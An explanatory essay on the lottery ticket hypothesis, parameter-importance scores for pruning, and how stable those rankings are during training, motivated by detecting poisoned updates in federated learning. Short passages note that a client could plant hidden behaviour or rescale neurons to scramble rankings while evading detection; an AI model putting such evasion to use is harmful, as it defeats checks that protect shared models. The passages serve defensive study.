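# The lottery ticket hypothesis and the stability of parameter-importance rankings during training

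## Background: weights, training, pruning and rankings

In *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle and Carbin (2018) proposed that a large, untrained neural network contains a much smaller one that can match the full network's accuracy when trained alone from the same starting values. They found the smaller network by ranking the large network's weights (its adjustable numbers) by importance and removing the lowest-ranked ones.

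If that ranking stays fairly stable while a network trains, at least at its top and bottom, a sudden change in it might indicate something unusual, such as one participant in a shared training project tampering with the model. Whether the ranking is that stable is an empirical question, and understanding the evidence requires some basic concepts.

### Weights and how training changes them

A neural network turns an input, such as the pixel values of a photograph, into an output, such as a guess at what the photograph shows. Its basic unit, the neuron, multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds the products and another adjustable number (the bias), and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer's outputs are the next layer's inputs. The weights and biases are the network's parameters. Nearly all of them are weights, so "weight"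 and "parameter" are interchangeable for most purposes.

Training, as de Miranda, de Lima and Farias (2025), in *An introduction to Neural Networks for Physicists*, put it, is essentially repeated updating of the weights. The updates need a target, and the loss provides one: a single number measuring how far the outputs are from the right answers. Take a network with one weight, w, which multiplies the input 3 and ought to produce 9. If w starts at 2, the output is 6 and the squared error is 9. The gradient is the slope of the loss with respect to the weight, here −18, so a small increase in w lowers the loss. Gradient descent steps against the slope:

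new w = old w − learning rate × gradient

With a learning rate of 0.01, w rises to 2.18 and the loss falls to about 6.05. With a learning rate of 0.2, w rises to 5.6, the output overshoots to 16.8, and the loss is nearly 61. In a real network, the gradient is a long list of slopes, one for each parameter, and each step adjusts every parameter by its own amount.

In the toy example, the error grows at each step if the learning rate is above 1/9, which is 2 divided by the curvature of the loss (18). Kalra and Barkeshli (2024), in *Why Warmup the Learning Rate?*, use the same threshold, 2 divided by the curvature, for real networks, where the curvature changes during training. This is why practitioners often use warmup, raising the learning rate in equal increments from near zero to its target. Kalra and Barkeshli found that by far the main benefit is that the network can then tolerate a higher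 target, because the early steps bring it to flatter regions of the loss. Frankle and Carbin needed warmup to find winning tickets at higher learning rates in their deeper networks.

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the gradient at each step from a small random batch of examples, because computing it over all the training data would be slow. One full pass through the data is an epoch.

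Training starts from random weights. A number called the seed initializes the random-number generator, so reusing the seed reproduces the same weights. A second seed usually fixes the order of the training data. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) separated the effects of the two seeds by training a language model of 300 million parameters five times under each of three conditions. The standard deviation of the loss across runs was 0.0082 when both seeds varied, 0.0076 when only the initialization varied and 0.0072 when only the data order varied. Five runs are too few to make much of the differences between these figures, but varying either seed alone evidently produces most of the spread. The phrase "the same network, trained twice" is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies which seeds changed, and a ranking might be stable under a new data order but not under a new initialization.

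### The datasets and networks that recur

Most of the experiments use image classification, and most of the networks are convolutional. A convolutional network slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the image to detect local patterns.

- **MNIST:** handwritten digits in images 28 pixels square, the easiest of the three datasets.
- **CIFAR-10:** small colour photographs in ten classes.
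- **ImageNet:** about 1.2 million training photographs in a thousand classes.
- **LeNet:** usually LeNet-300-100, a non-convolutional network with hidden layers of 300 and 100 neurons and about 266,000 weights.
- **VGG:** a plain stack of convolutional layers with a few ordinary layers on top; VGG-16 has 138 million parameters in its ImageNet version.
- **ResNet:** a convolutional network with shortcuts that carry a layer's input past it. Sizes vary enormously, and the "Resnet-18" that Frankle and Carbin trained on CIFAR-10 has only 274,000 weights.

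### Pruning and masks

Pruning removes parameters from a network, usually by fixing them at zero. A mask records the choice as a list of ones (keep) and zeros (remove), and multiplying the weights by the mask, position by position, gives the pruned network. Suppose the weights are 0.9, −0.05, 0.4, 0.01 and −0.7, and the two smallest in absolute size have to go. The mask is then 1, 0, 1, 0, 1. The fraction remaining is 60%, and the sparsity, the share removed, is 40%. (Frankle and Carbin use "sparsity" for the share that remains, so their figures need some care.)

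The simplest importance score for a weight is its magnitude, or absolute size. In *Learning both Weights and Connections for Efficient Neural Networks*, Han, Tran and colleagues (2015) trained a network, removed every weight whose magnitude was below a threshold, and retrained the rest. This reduced AlexNet, an image classifier, from 61 million parameters to 6.7 million with no loss of accuracy. Retraining raised the share of connections they could remove without losing accuracy from about half to about eight ninths. Many of the removed weights were therefore dispensable only because the remaining weights could adjust to their absence, so their removal doesn't show that the trained network made no use of them.

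One-shot pruning trains the network, ranks the parameters once and removes all the parameters to be pruned in a single step. Iterative pruning removes some of them, retrains the network, ranks the remaining parameters and prunes again. Frankle and Carbin typically removed 20% of the surviving weights in each round, which is why they report results at odd percentages, such as about 51% of LeNet's weights remaining after three rounds and about 21% after seven.

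Han and colleagues found that pruning in stages raised the compression of AlexNet from five-fold to nine-fold without reducing accuracy, and the field came to prefer iterative pruning, often without comparing it to one-shot pruning. *One Shot vs. Iterative* (Janusz, Wojnar and colleagues, 2025) compared the two using the same importance score and final sparsity. One-shot pruning tended to do better when removing a modest share of the weights, and iterative pruning when removing a large share. Part of the appeal of iterative pruning must be that retraining changes the order of the weights, because otherwise ten rounds of ranking would select exactly the same weights as one.

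### Why small networks seemed hard to train

Pruning a trained network reduces the computation needed to run it, but not the computation already spent training it. The obvious alternative is to train the small network from the start, but for years the evidence was that this worked badly. In *Pruning Filters for Efficient ConvNets*, Li, Kadav and colleagues (2016) removed whole filters from networks trained on CIFAR-10. A pruned ResNet-56 had an error of 6.94% when they retrained it from its surviving weights and 8.69% when they trained the same architecture from scratch. For VGG-16, the errors were 6.60% and 6.88%.

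Li and colleagues suggested that networks of small capacity may be difficult to train. Their results fit that explanation poorly, because the ResNet had the large gap after losing only 14% of its parameters, while the VGG network had a small gap after losing 64%. Han and colleagues instead proposed that the features in a trained convolutional network are adapted to one another, and that gradient descent cannot easily recover them once some layers are reinitialized. They advised keeping the surviving weights at their trained values.

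*Rethinking the Value of Network Pruning* (2018) reports that when whole filters are pruned, VGG-16 and ResNet-50 models trained from scratch almost always beat the fine-tuned ones. Training from scratch is more clearly difficult after unstructured pruning, which removes individual weights in an irregular pattern. In this setting, Frankle and Carbin found that resetting the remaining weights to their original random values made the small network trainable. But *Sign-In to the Lottery* (2025) still calls training sparse networks from scratch "a hard problem".

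### Comparing two rankings

To tell whether a ranking is stable, we need to measure how much two rankings agree. Three measures are in common use, and they can give very different results. Suppose we rank a network's five parameters early in training and again at the end. The masks below keep the top two parameters in each ranking.

| Parameter | Early rank | Late rank | Rank change | Early mask | Late mask |
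|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| D | 4 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| E | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Jaccard similarity is the number of members two sets share divided by the number of distinct members across both. It ranges from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical). The early top two are A and B, and the late top two are A and C. They share one of three distinct members, so their similarity is 1/3.

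Hamming distance counts the positions at which two masks differ. These masks differ at two positions, B and C. Dividing that count by the length of the mask gives the mask distance, which is 2/5, or 0.4. This time, 0 means the masks are identical.

Spearman correlation uses the whole ranking and needs no cutoff. With n items, no ties, and d for each item's rank change, it is

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

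The squared changes add up to 4, so ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. A value of 1 means the order is the same, −1 means it is reversed, and 0 means there is no tendency either way.

So the two rankings look similar by Spearman correlation and rather different by Jaccard similarity. If the cutoff moves by one place, to the top three, both sets become A, B and C. The Jaccard similarity then rises to 1 and the mask distance falls to 0, although the rankings have not changed. With millions of parameters, a single swap at the boundary no longer matters, but the choice of cutoff still does. Spearman correlation, by contrast, pools every parameter into one figure, so it can be high even when many of the parameters in the top 1% change.

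Mask distance can also be misleading. Two masks that each keep a random 10% of the parameters differ, on average, at only 18% of positions, because most positions are zero in both. A mask distance of 0.18 therefore looks like close agreement, even though it is the value expected by chance. The corresponding Jaccard similarity is about 0.05, which is much harder to misread as agreement.

All three measures also assume that each position in one network corresponds to the same position in the other. This holds within a single training run but may not hold between runs from different seeds, because swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, along with all their connections, leaves the network's output unchanged. In *Sparse Training from Random Initialization*, Adnan, Jain and colleagues (2025) took a mask from one network and reordered it to match the neurons of a second network with a different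 initialization. The reordered mask gave better accuracy than the original. Some of the apparent difference between two runs in which parameters matter can therefore come from how the neurons are numbered.

### Federated averaging

Federated learning trains one shared model on data that stay with their owners, for instance on people's phones. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced the standard method, federated averaging. In each round, a central server sends the current model to a random selection of participants, called clients. Each client trains the model on its own data and returns the new weights, which the server averages, counting each client in proportion to its number of examples. If a client with 600 examples returns 0.5 for some weight and a client with 200 returns 0.1, the new value is 0.4.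 Averaging depends on the models having a common starting point. When McMahan and colleagues averaged two MNIST models trained from different seeds, the result was bad, but when the two models shared a seed, their average had a lower loss on the full training set than either model.

The clients' data usually differ, since one person photographs dogs and another photographs receipts. Such data are called non-IID (not "independent and identically distributed"), meaning that no single client's examples represent the whole population. A poisoned update is one that a client makes to damage the shared model or plant hidden behaviour in it. The server sees only the updates, never the data, and an honest client with odd data may also send an odd update. Importance rankings look attractive as a practical way to tell poisoned updates from honest ones.

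### Four premises

The argument for using importance rankings as signals has four steps, and each can fail separately.

1. **Importance is unequal.** Some parameters matter far more than others. Pruning results make this plausible, but they mostly concern what a network can do without after retraining.
2. **A cheap score measures it.** The direct test is to remove a parameter and see how much the loss rises. For VGG-16 that would take 138 million separate tests for one ranking, so everything depends on a substitute such as magnitude.
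3. **The ends of the ranking persist.** The most and least important parameters keep their places during training better than those in the middle. Persistence here has to mean more than chance overlap, and more than the slow movement of all weights late in training.
4. **Departures from that pattern are informative.** If honest training leaves the ends mostly in place, an update that reshuffles them deserves suspicion. This fails if honest clients with unusual data reshuffle them just as much, or if an attacker can do harm while leaving the ranking alone.

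## Ways to score the importance of a parameter

The direct way to measure a parameter's importance is to set that parameter alone to zero and see how much the loss rises. Le Cun, Denker and Solla called this rise the parameter's saliency in *Optimal Brain Damage* (1990). They considered it "prohibitively laborious" to delete each parameter in turn, even though their network had only 2,578 of them.

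Testing each parameter separately is now far less practical. Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues (2024) ran VGG-16 on a batch of 128 images in about 0.2 seconds (*A rescaling-invariant Lipschitz bound based on path-metrics for modern ReLU network parameterizations*). At that speed, testing all 138 million parameters on a single batch would take more than ten months, and the ranking would be out of date after the next training step. They scored every weight by magnitude in 1.4 milliseconds.

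Deleting a parameter and measuring the change in loss is the reference test that scores that take less compute are supposed to approximate. Removing a parameter sometimes lowers the loss, so researchers have to choose how to score harmful parameters. *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning* (Molchanov, Mallya and colleagues, 2019) squares the change, so a harmful parameter scores as high as a helpful one with an effect of the same size.

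### Estimating the rise without deleting anything

A Taylor expansion estimates a function near a point from its derivatives at that point. If one weight w changes by an amount d and nothing else moves, then

change in loss ≈ g × d + ½ × h × d²

where g is the gradient and h is the curvature, the rate at which the gradient itself changes. Deleting the weight means d = −w, which gives

rise in loss ≈ −g × w + ½ × h × w²

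The one-weight network from the previous section, with input 3, target 9 and w = 2, can be used to check the estimate. Its gradient is −18 and its curvature is 18, so the estimated increase in loss from setting w to zero is 36 + 36 = 72. The actual loss rises from 9 to 81, which is the same increase. The estimate is exact only because this loss is a quadratic function of w, so for a real network it is generally approximate.

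**|gradient × weight|** keeps the first term and drops its sign. It takes almost no extra compute, because training computes the gradients anyway. In the toy network it gives 36, half the true rise. Once training brings w to 3, the gradient and the score are both zero, although deleting the weight would now raise the loss from 0 to 81. In practice the score doesn't vanish, because gradients on small batches keep fluctuating. Molchanov and colleagues square it on each batch and then average, so at the end of training the score mostly reflects the size of those fluctuations.

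The Optimal Brain Damage score is **½ × h × w²**, where w is the parameter's value and h is the second derivative of the loss with respect to it. The score assumes that training has reached a minimum, so the gradient term is zero, that the loss is close to a parabola, and that the effect of deleting several parameters is the sum of their separate effects. Le Cun and colleagues showed how to compute every h with about as much computation as the gradients take. On their digit-recognition network, deleting parameters in the order of this score raised the loss much less than deleting them by magnitude, and deleting them at random raised it too much to plot on the same graph. The predicted loss agreed well with the actual loss until about 30% of the parameters had been deleted.

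**The Optimal Brain Surgeon score** drops the third assumption. Hassibi and Stork, in *Second order derivatives for network pruning* (1993), asked how much the loss would rise if the remaining weights could shift to compensate for the deletion. This requires the Hessian, H, a table of second derivatives for every pair of weights. The off-diagonal entries show how changing one weight alters the gradient of another. Minimizing the rise in loss, subject to the condition that weight q ends at zero, gives

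rise in loss ≈ w² / (2 × [H⁻¹]qq)

where [H⁻¹]qq is the diagonal entry for weight q in the inverse of H. The same calculation gives the new values of all the other weights.

If no two weights interact, the off-diagonal entries are zero and the formula reduces to ½ × h × w². If every weight also has the same curvature, ranking weights by magnitude is correct. Hassibi and Stork found strong interactions in every problem they examined. In one, a nine-weight network had learned XOR (output 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1). Magnitude, Optimal Brain Damage and Optimal Brain Surgeon each gave a different weight the lowest score. Only deleting the weight chosen with Optimal Brain Surgeon left a network that could still solve XOR, and retraining did not fix the other two.

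The obstacle is size. For VGG-16, H would have about 19 quadrillion entries.

### Squared gradients and updates

Another family of scores starts from the squared gradient. Its average over examples is the diagonal of the Fisher information, which measures how much the network's output probabilities shift when a weight changes slightly. For the usual classification losses, this average can substitute for h and takes less compute.

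Fisher information alone ignores how far a weight must move to reach zero, as Berman, Fu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Optimal Pruning for Neural Architectures using Fisher Information Distances*. A tiny weight can therefore get a high score if the network's output is sensitive to it, even though pruning would barely change the weight. They instead multiply the square root of the Fisher information by the weight's magnitude, which they derive as an approximate distance between the network before and after the deletion. This product ranks weights exactly as Optimal Brain Damage would with Fisher information in place of h.

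**|update × weight|** multiplies a weight's change over a period of training by its value at the end of that period. Han, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Attack-tolerant Federated Learning via Critical Parameter Analysis*, use it to compare clients' updates. They reason that the update reflects how strongly training is pushing on a parameter, and that the weight reflects how much the parameter contributes to predictions. The score suits a server that sees weights but no data.

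A better justification for |update × weight| is that after one small step of plain gradient descent, it gives practically the same ranking as |gradient × weight|, because the step changes each weight by the learning rate times its gradient. Over many steps the two scores match less closely, because the update adds up gradients taken at different points. A weight that moves away and comes back has an update near zero, even if its gradients were large along the way.

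### Four weights and seven orders

The numbers below are invented. Only weights A and C interact, with an off-diagonal Hessian entry of 1.2. The loss is quadratic, so the reference test can be calculated exactly. For simplicity, each weight has a single gradient, which is also used to compute its squared gradient.

| | A | B | C | D | Order, most important first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight, w | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.1 | |
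| Gradient, g | 0.05 | 0.3 | −0.4 | −0.9 | |
| Curvature, h | 0.2 | 0.4 | 8 | 16 | |
| Size of last epoch's update | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.2 | |
| Magnitude | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.1 | A, B, C, D |
| Gradient × weight | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.09 | B, C, A, D |
| Squared gradient | 0.0025 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.81 | D, C, B, A |
| Update × weight | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.02 | A, C, B, D |
| Optimal Brain Damage | 0.40 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.08 | C, A, B, D |
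| Optimal Brain Surgeon | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.08 | B, C, D, A |
| Reference test | 0.30 | −0.10 | 1.20 | 0.17 | C, A, D, B |

The weights are ranked differently in every row. Pruning half of them by magnitude keeps A and B, while pruning half by squared gradient keeps C and D, so the two sets of kept weights have a Jaccard similarity of zero.

Weight B tops two of the rankings, yet deleting it would improve the network. Its large gradient is a sign that training is still reducing it, which the two second-order scores don't capture because they assume that training has finished. Weight A is the largest, and deleting it does real damage if the other weights stay fixed, but adjusting C can make up for nearly all of that damage, so Optimal Brain Surgeon ranks A last. Optimal Brain Damage measures the effect of deleting a weight from the network as it stands, while Optimal Brain Surgeon measures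 the effect after the remaining weights have been adjusted.

Real networks are less contrived, but the choice of score still matters, and winning tickets found with different scores overlap little.

### Agreement with the reference test

Molchanov and colleagues ran the reference test on convolutional filters instead of single weights, which cut the number of deletions from millions to thousands. They then calculated the Spearman correlation between each faster score and the measured change in loss, across all layers of networks trained on ImageNet.

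| Network | Gradient-based score | Magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 0.965 | 0.587 |
| VGG-11 | 0.999 | 0.812 |
| DenseNet-201 | 0.932 | 0.300 |

The gradient-based figures come from the best of several versions of the score, so they overstate its general advantage over magnitude. This version measures the gradient just after batch normalization, a step that rescales each filter's output. On a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, measuring the gradient just before that step instead cut the correlation from 0.924 to 0.295. When applied directly to the filter weights of the same network, the gradient-based score reached 0.892 and magnitude reached 0.861, a small difference. A high correlation for filters also doesn't guarantee one for single weights, because each filter pools hundreds or thousands of weights, which gives noise more chance to average out.

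There is less direct evidence for single weights. Berman and colleagues pruned small networks without retraining them, so that the results would depend only on the score. They used a plain network and a vision transformer (an image classifier built like a language model), each trained on MNIST and on CIFAR-10. Fisher information alone did worse than magnitude in three of the four cases and equalled it in the fourth. A combined score, magnitude times the square root of Fisher information, beat both in all four cases when it was recomputed during pruning. When half of the CIFAR-10 transformer's parameters were removed, pruning by Fisher information kept 29% of the original accuracy, while pruning by the combined score kept more than 94%. The largest network had about 546,000 parameters, so the size of the advantage may not carry over to big models.

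A score that predicts the immediate rise in loss also may not predict how well the pruned network will finally perform. *Is Oracle Pruning the True Oracle?* (2024) measured the rank correlation between the scores of the pruned parameters and final test accuracy, and found −0.006 for magnitude and 0.046 for a gradient-based score. According to the paper, the signs are mildly favourable to magnitude and unfavourable to the gradient-based score, but with p-values of 0.91 and 0.39, neither correlation is statistically distinguishable from zero.

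### When two weights do the same job

Suppose a network adds two terms, each an input of 1 multiplied by a weight of 2, and the loss is zero as long as the sum is at least 1. Deleting either weight lowers the sum from 4 to 2, which leaves the loss at zero, but deleting both raises the loss to 1. The reference test therefore gives each weight an importance of zero, although the network needs one of them. The gradient and the curvature are also zero, so every score derived from the expansion is wrong in the same way. Magnitude doesn't depend on the loss and gives each weight a score of 2, so it happens to avoid this mistake.

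The problem isn't limited to losses with a flat region. Suppose the loss is (a + b − 2)², with a and b both equal to 1. Optimal Brain Damage gives each weight a score of 1, so it predicts that deleting both will raise the loss by 2. The actual rise is 4, because the weights interact. If the other weight can adjust, deleting a doesn't raise the loss, because b can move to 2. But b then has a score of 4 and can no longer be deleted without raising the loss, as it could have been before a was deleted.

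So importance is a property of sets of parameters, and a single parameter's score is valid only for the current state of the rest of the network. Le Cun and colleagues gave interactions between parameters as one reason their predictions failed when they deleted more than 30% of the parameters. *OrthoReg* (2020) makes the same objection to methods that add up the importance of separate filters, because filters within a layer tend to be highly correlated.

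Redundancy among parameters is a serious problem mainly for heavy pruning, and the usual response is to prune iteratively, recomputing the scores in every round. Molchanov and colleagues removed around 2% of the filters at a time. When they instead removed 10,000 neurons from a ResNet-101 in one step, the final error was 0.68 percentage points higher. But when they pruned a few neurons from the first layer of a small network, choosing the single best neuron each time did about as well as trying every combination.

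Redundancy between parameters also complicates tracking rankings over time. A parameter's rank can change sharply while its value stays the same, because another parameter that serves the same function has grown or shrunk.

### The same function with different weights

Most of the networks discussed here use the ReLU, a function that passes positive numbers through unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Multiplying a positive input by 10 multiplies the output by 10. Multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 therefore leaves the network computing exactly the same function.

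A neuron with an incoming weight of 0.2, an outgoing weight of 3 and an input of 1 contributes 0.6 to the output. Suppose the loss rises by 1 for each unit of output.

| | Incoming, before | Outgoing, before | Incoming, after | Outgoing, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.2 | 3 | 2 | 0.3 |
| Gradient | 3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 2 |
| Gradient × weight | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The rankings by magnitude and by squared gradient have both reversed. The score |gradient × weight| is unchanged, because the gradient shrinks by the same factor as the weight grows. So is ½ × h × w², because h falls by a factor of 100 and w² rises by the same factor. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) shows that scaling each neuron by its own factor can also put a ranking of neurons by output variance in any order.

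For scores based on updates, the effect of the rescaling depends on the optimizer. The rescaling leaves |update × weight| unchanged for one small step of plain gradient descent, but changes it with optimizers such as Adam, which take steps of roughly equal size whatever the size of the gradient.

Gonon and colleagues randomly rescaled the neurons of a trained ResNet-18. Magnitude pruning then selected a different mask, and accuracy after rewinding and retraining was much lower. They propose a score that rescaling does not change. To score a weight, they take every path from input to output that passes through it, multiply the absolute values of the weights along each path, and add up the products. On the unscaled network, pruning by this score matched the accuracy of magnitude pruning when either method removed between 10% and 80% of the weights.

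That tie suggests why magnitude works as well as it does. Normal training doesn't rescale neurons at random. *Pay Attention to Small Weights* (Zhou, Jacobs and colleagues, 2025) notes that, in an idealized two-layer ReLU network, training keeps the overall size of each neuron's incoming weights equal to that of its outgoing weight. Magnitudes are then comparable by default. But this only describes how training usually goes, and a participant could deliberately scramble a magnitude ranking by rescaling neurons, without changing the model's behaviour.

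### Magnitude early in training

The derivation of Optimal Brain Damage assumes a trained network, so it says nothing about why magnitude should identify important weights after only an epoch or two. Lubana and Dick (2020), in *A Gradient Flow Framework For Analyzing Network Pruning*, offer an explanation. They treat training as gradient descent with infinitely small steps. The distance the weights have travelled is then the accumulated gradient, and the loss falls at a rate equal to the squared length of the gradient. Combining the two gives, after training for a time T,

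(distance from initialization)² / T ≤ loss at the start − loss now

Initial weights are small, so a weight's distance from its initial value is roughly its magnitude. Lubana and Dick ranked filters by both measures and found an average correlation of 0.994 between the rankings. Large weights are therefore associated with a large fall in the loss, and Lubana and Dick conclude that a network that keeps its large weights will continue to learn faster.

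The inequality is only a bound, and it covers the weights taken together, so it doesn't prove that any particular large weight contributed its share of the improvement. The experiments give it some support. Lubana and Dick trained three image classifiers from scratch, alternating an epoch of training with the removal of some filters. After 25 such rounds on CIFAR-10, magnitude did better than |gradient × weight| by about half a percentage point in all three. With a single round, the gaps were the same or smaller, and on CIFAR-100 (a version with 100 classes), one network did better with |gradient × weight| by 0.7 points.

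They also show that, under the same idealization, w² changes at a rate of −2 × g × w, so |gradient × weight| is half the speed at which a weight's square is changing. A weight near the bottom of this ranking has either nearly stopped moving or is so small that even a quick change barely alters its square, like weight D in the invented example. The rankings by magnitude and by |gradient × weight| therefore need not be stable at the same time.

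Lubana and Dick also checked the product of a parameter and its change over an epoch, which is |update × weight|. Its correlation with |gradient × weight| rose as the pruning mask settled, so the score used in federated learning is better justified late in training than early on.

### Large gradients on small weights

Fine-tuning, which trains a finished model further on a new task, makes the rankings by magnitude and by gradient diverge. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned the language model BERT and a large vision transformer, and plotted each weight's gradient against its magnitude. The weights with large gradients were mostly small, except in the final classification layer. When they trained the vision transformer from scratch, this pattern was weak at first and grew stronger later. They suggest that the large weights hold features from the original training that the new task can reuse.

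The effect was measured as the median magnitude of the 0.01% of weights with the largest gradients, divided by the largest magnitude among the 80% of weights with the smallest gradients. This ratio was between 0.009 and 0.07 in the large transformer and between 0.04 and 0.20 in a tiny one. These numbers are less striking than they look, because a median divided by a maximum is small even when gradients are unrelated to magnitude. For a million normally distributed weights, it would be around 0.13. The large model's ratios are well below that, but some of the tiny model's are not.

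The association between small weights and large gradients is also loose at the extremes, since even the smallest 10% of weights did not include all of the 0.001% with the largest gradients. Still, it is clear enough that, in a fine-tuned model, ranking weights by squared gradient may partly reverse their ranking by magnitude. The product of magnitude and squared gradient is then likely to be similar for many weights, so small fluctuations would be enough to change their order.

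### Scores for large language models

Magnitude works poorly as an importance score for large language models, as *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) notes in its review of pruning methods. The common replacement is Wanda, which multiplies a weight's magnitude by the overall size of its inputs, measured on a small sample of text. *Bielik-Minitron-7B* (2026) explains that this helps because a few input dimensions in a language model consistently have much larger values than the rest, so a small weight on one of them can matter more than a large weight elsewhere.

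The Wanda score follows from the expansion. If the loss is the squared error in a single layer's output, the curvature h for a weight w is twice the sum of its squared inputs, so ½ × h × w² is the square of the Wanda score. Wanda is therefore Optimal Brain Damage applied one layer at a time, using the error in that layer's output instead of the network's final loss.

SparseGPT adapts Optimal Brain Surgeon. According to *Sink-Aware Pruning for Diffusion Language Models* (2026), it removes weights with a small estimated effect on the layer's output and updates the remaining weights to reduce the error. Recent papers disagree about whether this extra computation gives better results than Wanda. The 2025 paper on sparse autoencoders and *Bielik-Minitron-7B* call the two methods comparable, while *F-WANDA* (2026) rates SparseGPT's quality higher but says it takes roughly ten times as much computation.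 *F-WANDA* adds Fisher information to Wanda, arguing that matching each layer's output fails to identify which neurons most affect the final loss.

Wanda compares each weight only with others feeding the same neuron, and removes the same share from each neuron. The rescaling trick therefore doesn't affect it, because multiplying all of a neuron's incoming weights by 10 doesn't change their order. But Wanda as normally used doesn't rank weights across the whole network, so taking the "top 1% of parameters" by Wanda score requires comparing weights across neurons, which the method was designed to avoid.

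## Winning tickets: the hypothesis and its first experiments

Magnitude has many faults as an importance score, but Frankle and Carbin used it successfully to find winning tickets, small subnetworks that train well alone from their original random values. The tickets often learned faster than the full network and reached a higher accuracy. From these results, Frankle and Carbin proposed a hypothesis about which subnetworks exist and a conjecture about how training works, but their experiments test only the hypothesis.

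### The hypothesis and the conjecture

Let θ₀ be the random initial weights of a network, and m a mask over them. When the full network trains from θ₀, its loss on held-out validation examples reaches a minimum at iteration j, with an accuracy of a on test examples. When only the weights that m keeps are trained, each from its own value in θ₀, the minimum comes at iteration j′ with accuracy a′. According to the hypothesis, some mask m exists for which

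- j′ ≤ j, so training takes no longer;
- a′ ≥ a, so accuracy is no lower; and
- m has far fewer ones than the network has weights.

The mask and the initial values together make up the winning ticket. Without the third condition, the hypothesis would be trivially true, because a mask that keeps every weight satisfies the other two.

The hypothesis is only that such a mask exists. It leaves open how many there are and whether the trained full network depends on the same weights. It also doesn't require the initial values to be special, because a subnetwork that trained well from any initial values would qualify. *Lottery Ticket Preserves Weight Correlation* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2021) therefore also requires the ticket to clearly beat the same mask with new random values, a condition that is only implicit in the original.

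Frankle and Carbin conjecture, in what they call an untested claim, that "SGD seeks out and trains a subset of well-initialized weights". This would explain why large networks are easier to train, since they contain more candidate subnetworks and so have more chances of containing a good one. For example, a network of 200 weights has about 3 million times as many 20-weight subnetworks as a network of 100 weights.

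People often mistake the conjecture for the hypothesis. In *updating the lottery ticket hypothesis*, John Wentworth summarized the hypothesis as the claim that a subnetwork is already decent at the task when training starts, and that training reinforces it and dampens the others. A commenter replied that the original paper shows only that the subnetwork can train well alone, which doesn't mean that ordinary training "finds" it.

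Wentworth himself thought the stronger claim implausible, because removing connections changes what the remaining neurons compute. A neuron might respond to dogs once most of its inputs are removed, yet show no correlation with dogs while all its inputs are attached. Nothing would then lead gradient descent to strengthen it. *Exploring the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, a survey of the debate, judges the hypothesis well supported and the conjecture undecided. It also reports Daniel Filan's suggestion to compare the tickets that come from training and pruning with those that other methods find without training the full network. If the two sets were almost identical, that would be strong evidence for the conjecture.

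Bebchuk and Shavit (2026) provide some direct evidence from very small networks in *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space*. They mostly used networks with 16 or 32 hidden neurons that learn to evaluate logical formulas, a task for which the useful patterns of weights are known in advance. In one representative run, the full network reached an accuracy of 0.978. Applying a mask that kept only the largest quarter of the hidden layer's weights reduced this to 0.725. Applying the same mask to the random initial weights gave 0.856 with no further training and 0.963 after retraining. So choosing which weights to keep achieved part of what training normally does, much as Wentworth argued.

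But Bebchuk and Shavit also saw something like the selection that the conjecture describes. In the full network, some patterns that started out close to useful ones developed fully, while training removed others, mostly on neurons that had to carry several patterns at once. When the pruned network trained alone, however, the same pattern often appeared on a different neuron. The two runs therefore shared a family of patterns rather than a fixed set of connections.

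### Iterative magnitude pruning

Frankle and Carbin's method for finding tickets is iterative magnitude pruning.

1. Initialize the network at random and save the initial values, θ₀.
2. Train it for a fixed number of iterations (50,000 for LeNet).
3. Rank the surviving weights by their trained magnitudes and remove the smallest 20%.
4. Reset the survivors to their values in θ₀.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until few enough weights remain.

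The method ranks weights by their values at the end of training, then resets the survivors to their initial values. For example, a weight that begins at 0.02 and ends at 0.9 survives and goes back to 0.02. Frankle and Carbin also tried a version that leaves the reset (step 4) until after the last round, so that each round continues from the trained weights. Resetting in every round preserved accuracy and fast learning down to smaller network sizes than resetting only at the end.

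Each pruning round keeps 80% of the remaining weights, so 0.8ⁿ of the original weights are left after n rounds. The fractions for LeNet are slightly higher because its output layer, which has 1,000 of the network's 266,200 weights, loses only 10% per round.

| Rounds | 0.8ⁿ | Remaining in LeNet | Number of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 51.2% | 51.3% | about 136,500 |
| 7 | 21.0% | 21.1% | about 56,100 |
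| 9 | 13.4% | 13.5% | about 36,000 |
| 15 | 3.5% | 3.6% | about 9,500 |
| 16 | 2.8% | 2.9% | about 7,700 |

Finding a ticket with 3.6% of the weights takes 15 complete training runs before the ticket itself is trained. The method shows that small networks can train well, but it doesn't reduce the computation needed for training.

### LeNet on handwritten digits

Frankle and Carbin measured learning speed by the iteration at which validation loss was lowest, where a practitioner would stop training to avoid overfitting. Averaged over five trials, LeNet's winning tickets learned faster with each round of pruning until 21.1% of the weights remained, when they reached their lowest validation loss 38% sooner than the full network. Test accuracy kept rising with slightly more pruning and was more than 0.3 percentage points above the full network's when 13.5% of the weights remained. It returned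 to the full network's level at 3.6%.

These gains in accuracy don't come from fitting the training data better. By the end of training, nearly all the networks classified every training example correctly, but the tickets were still up to 0.35 percentage points more accurate on the test set.

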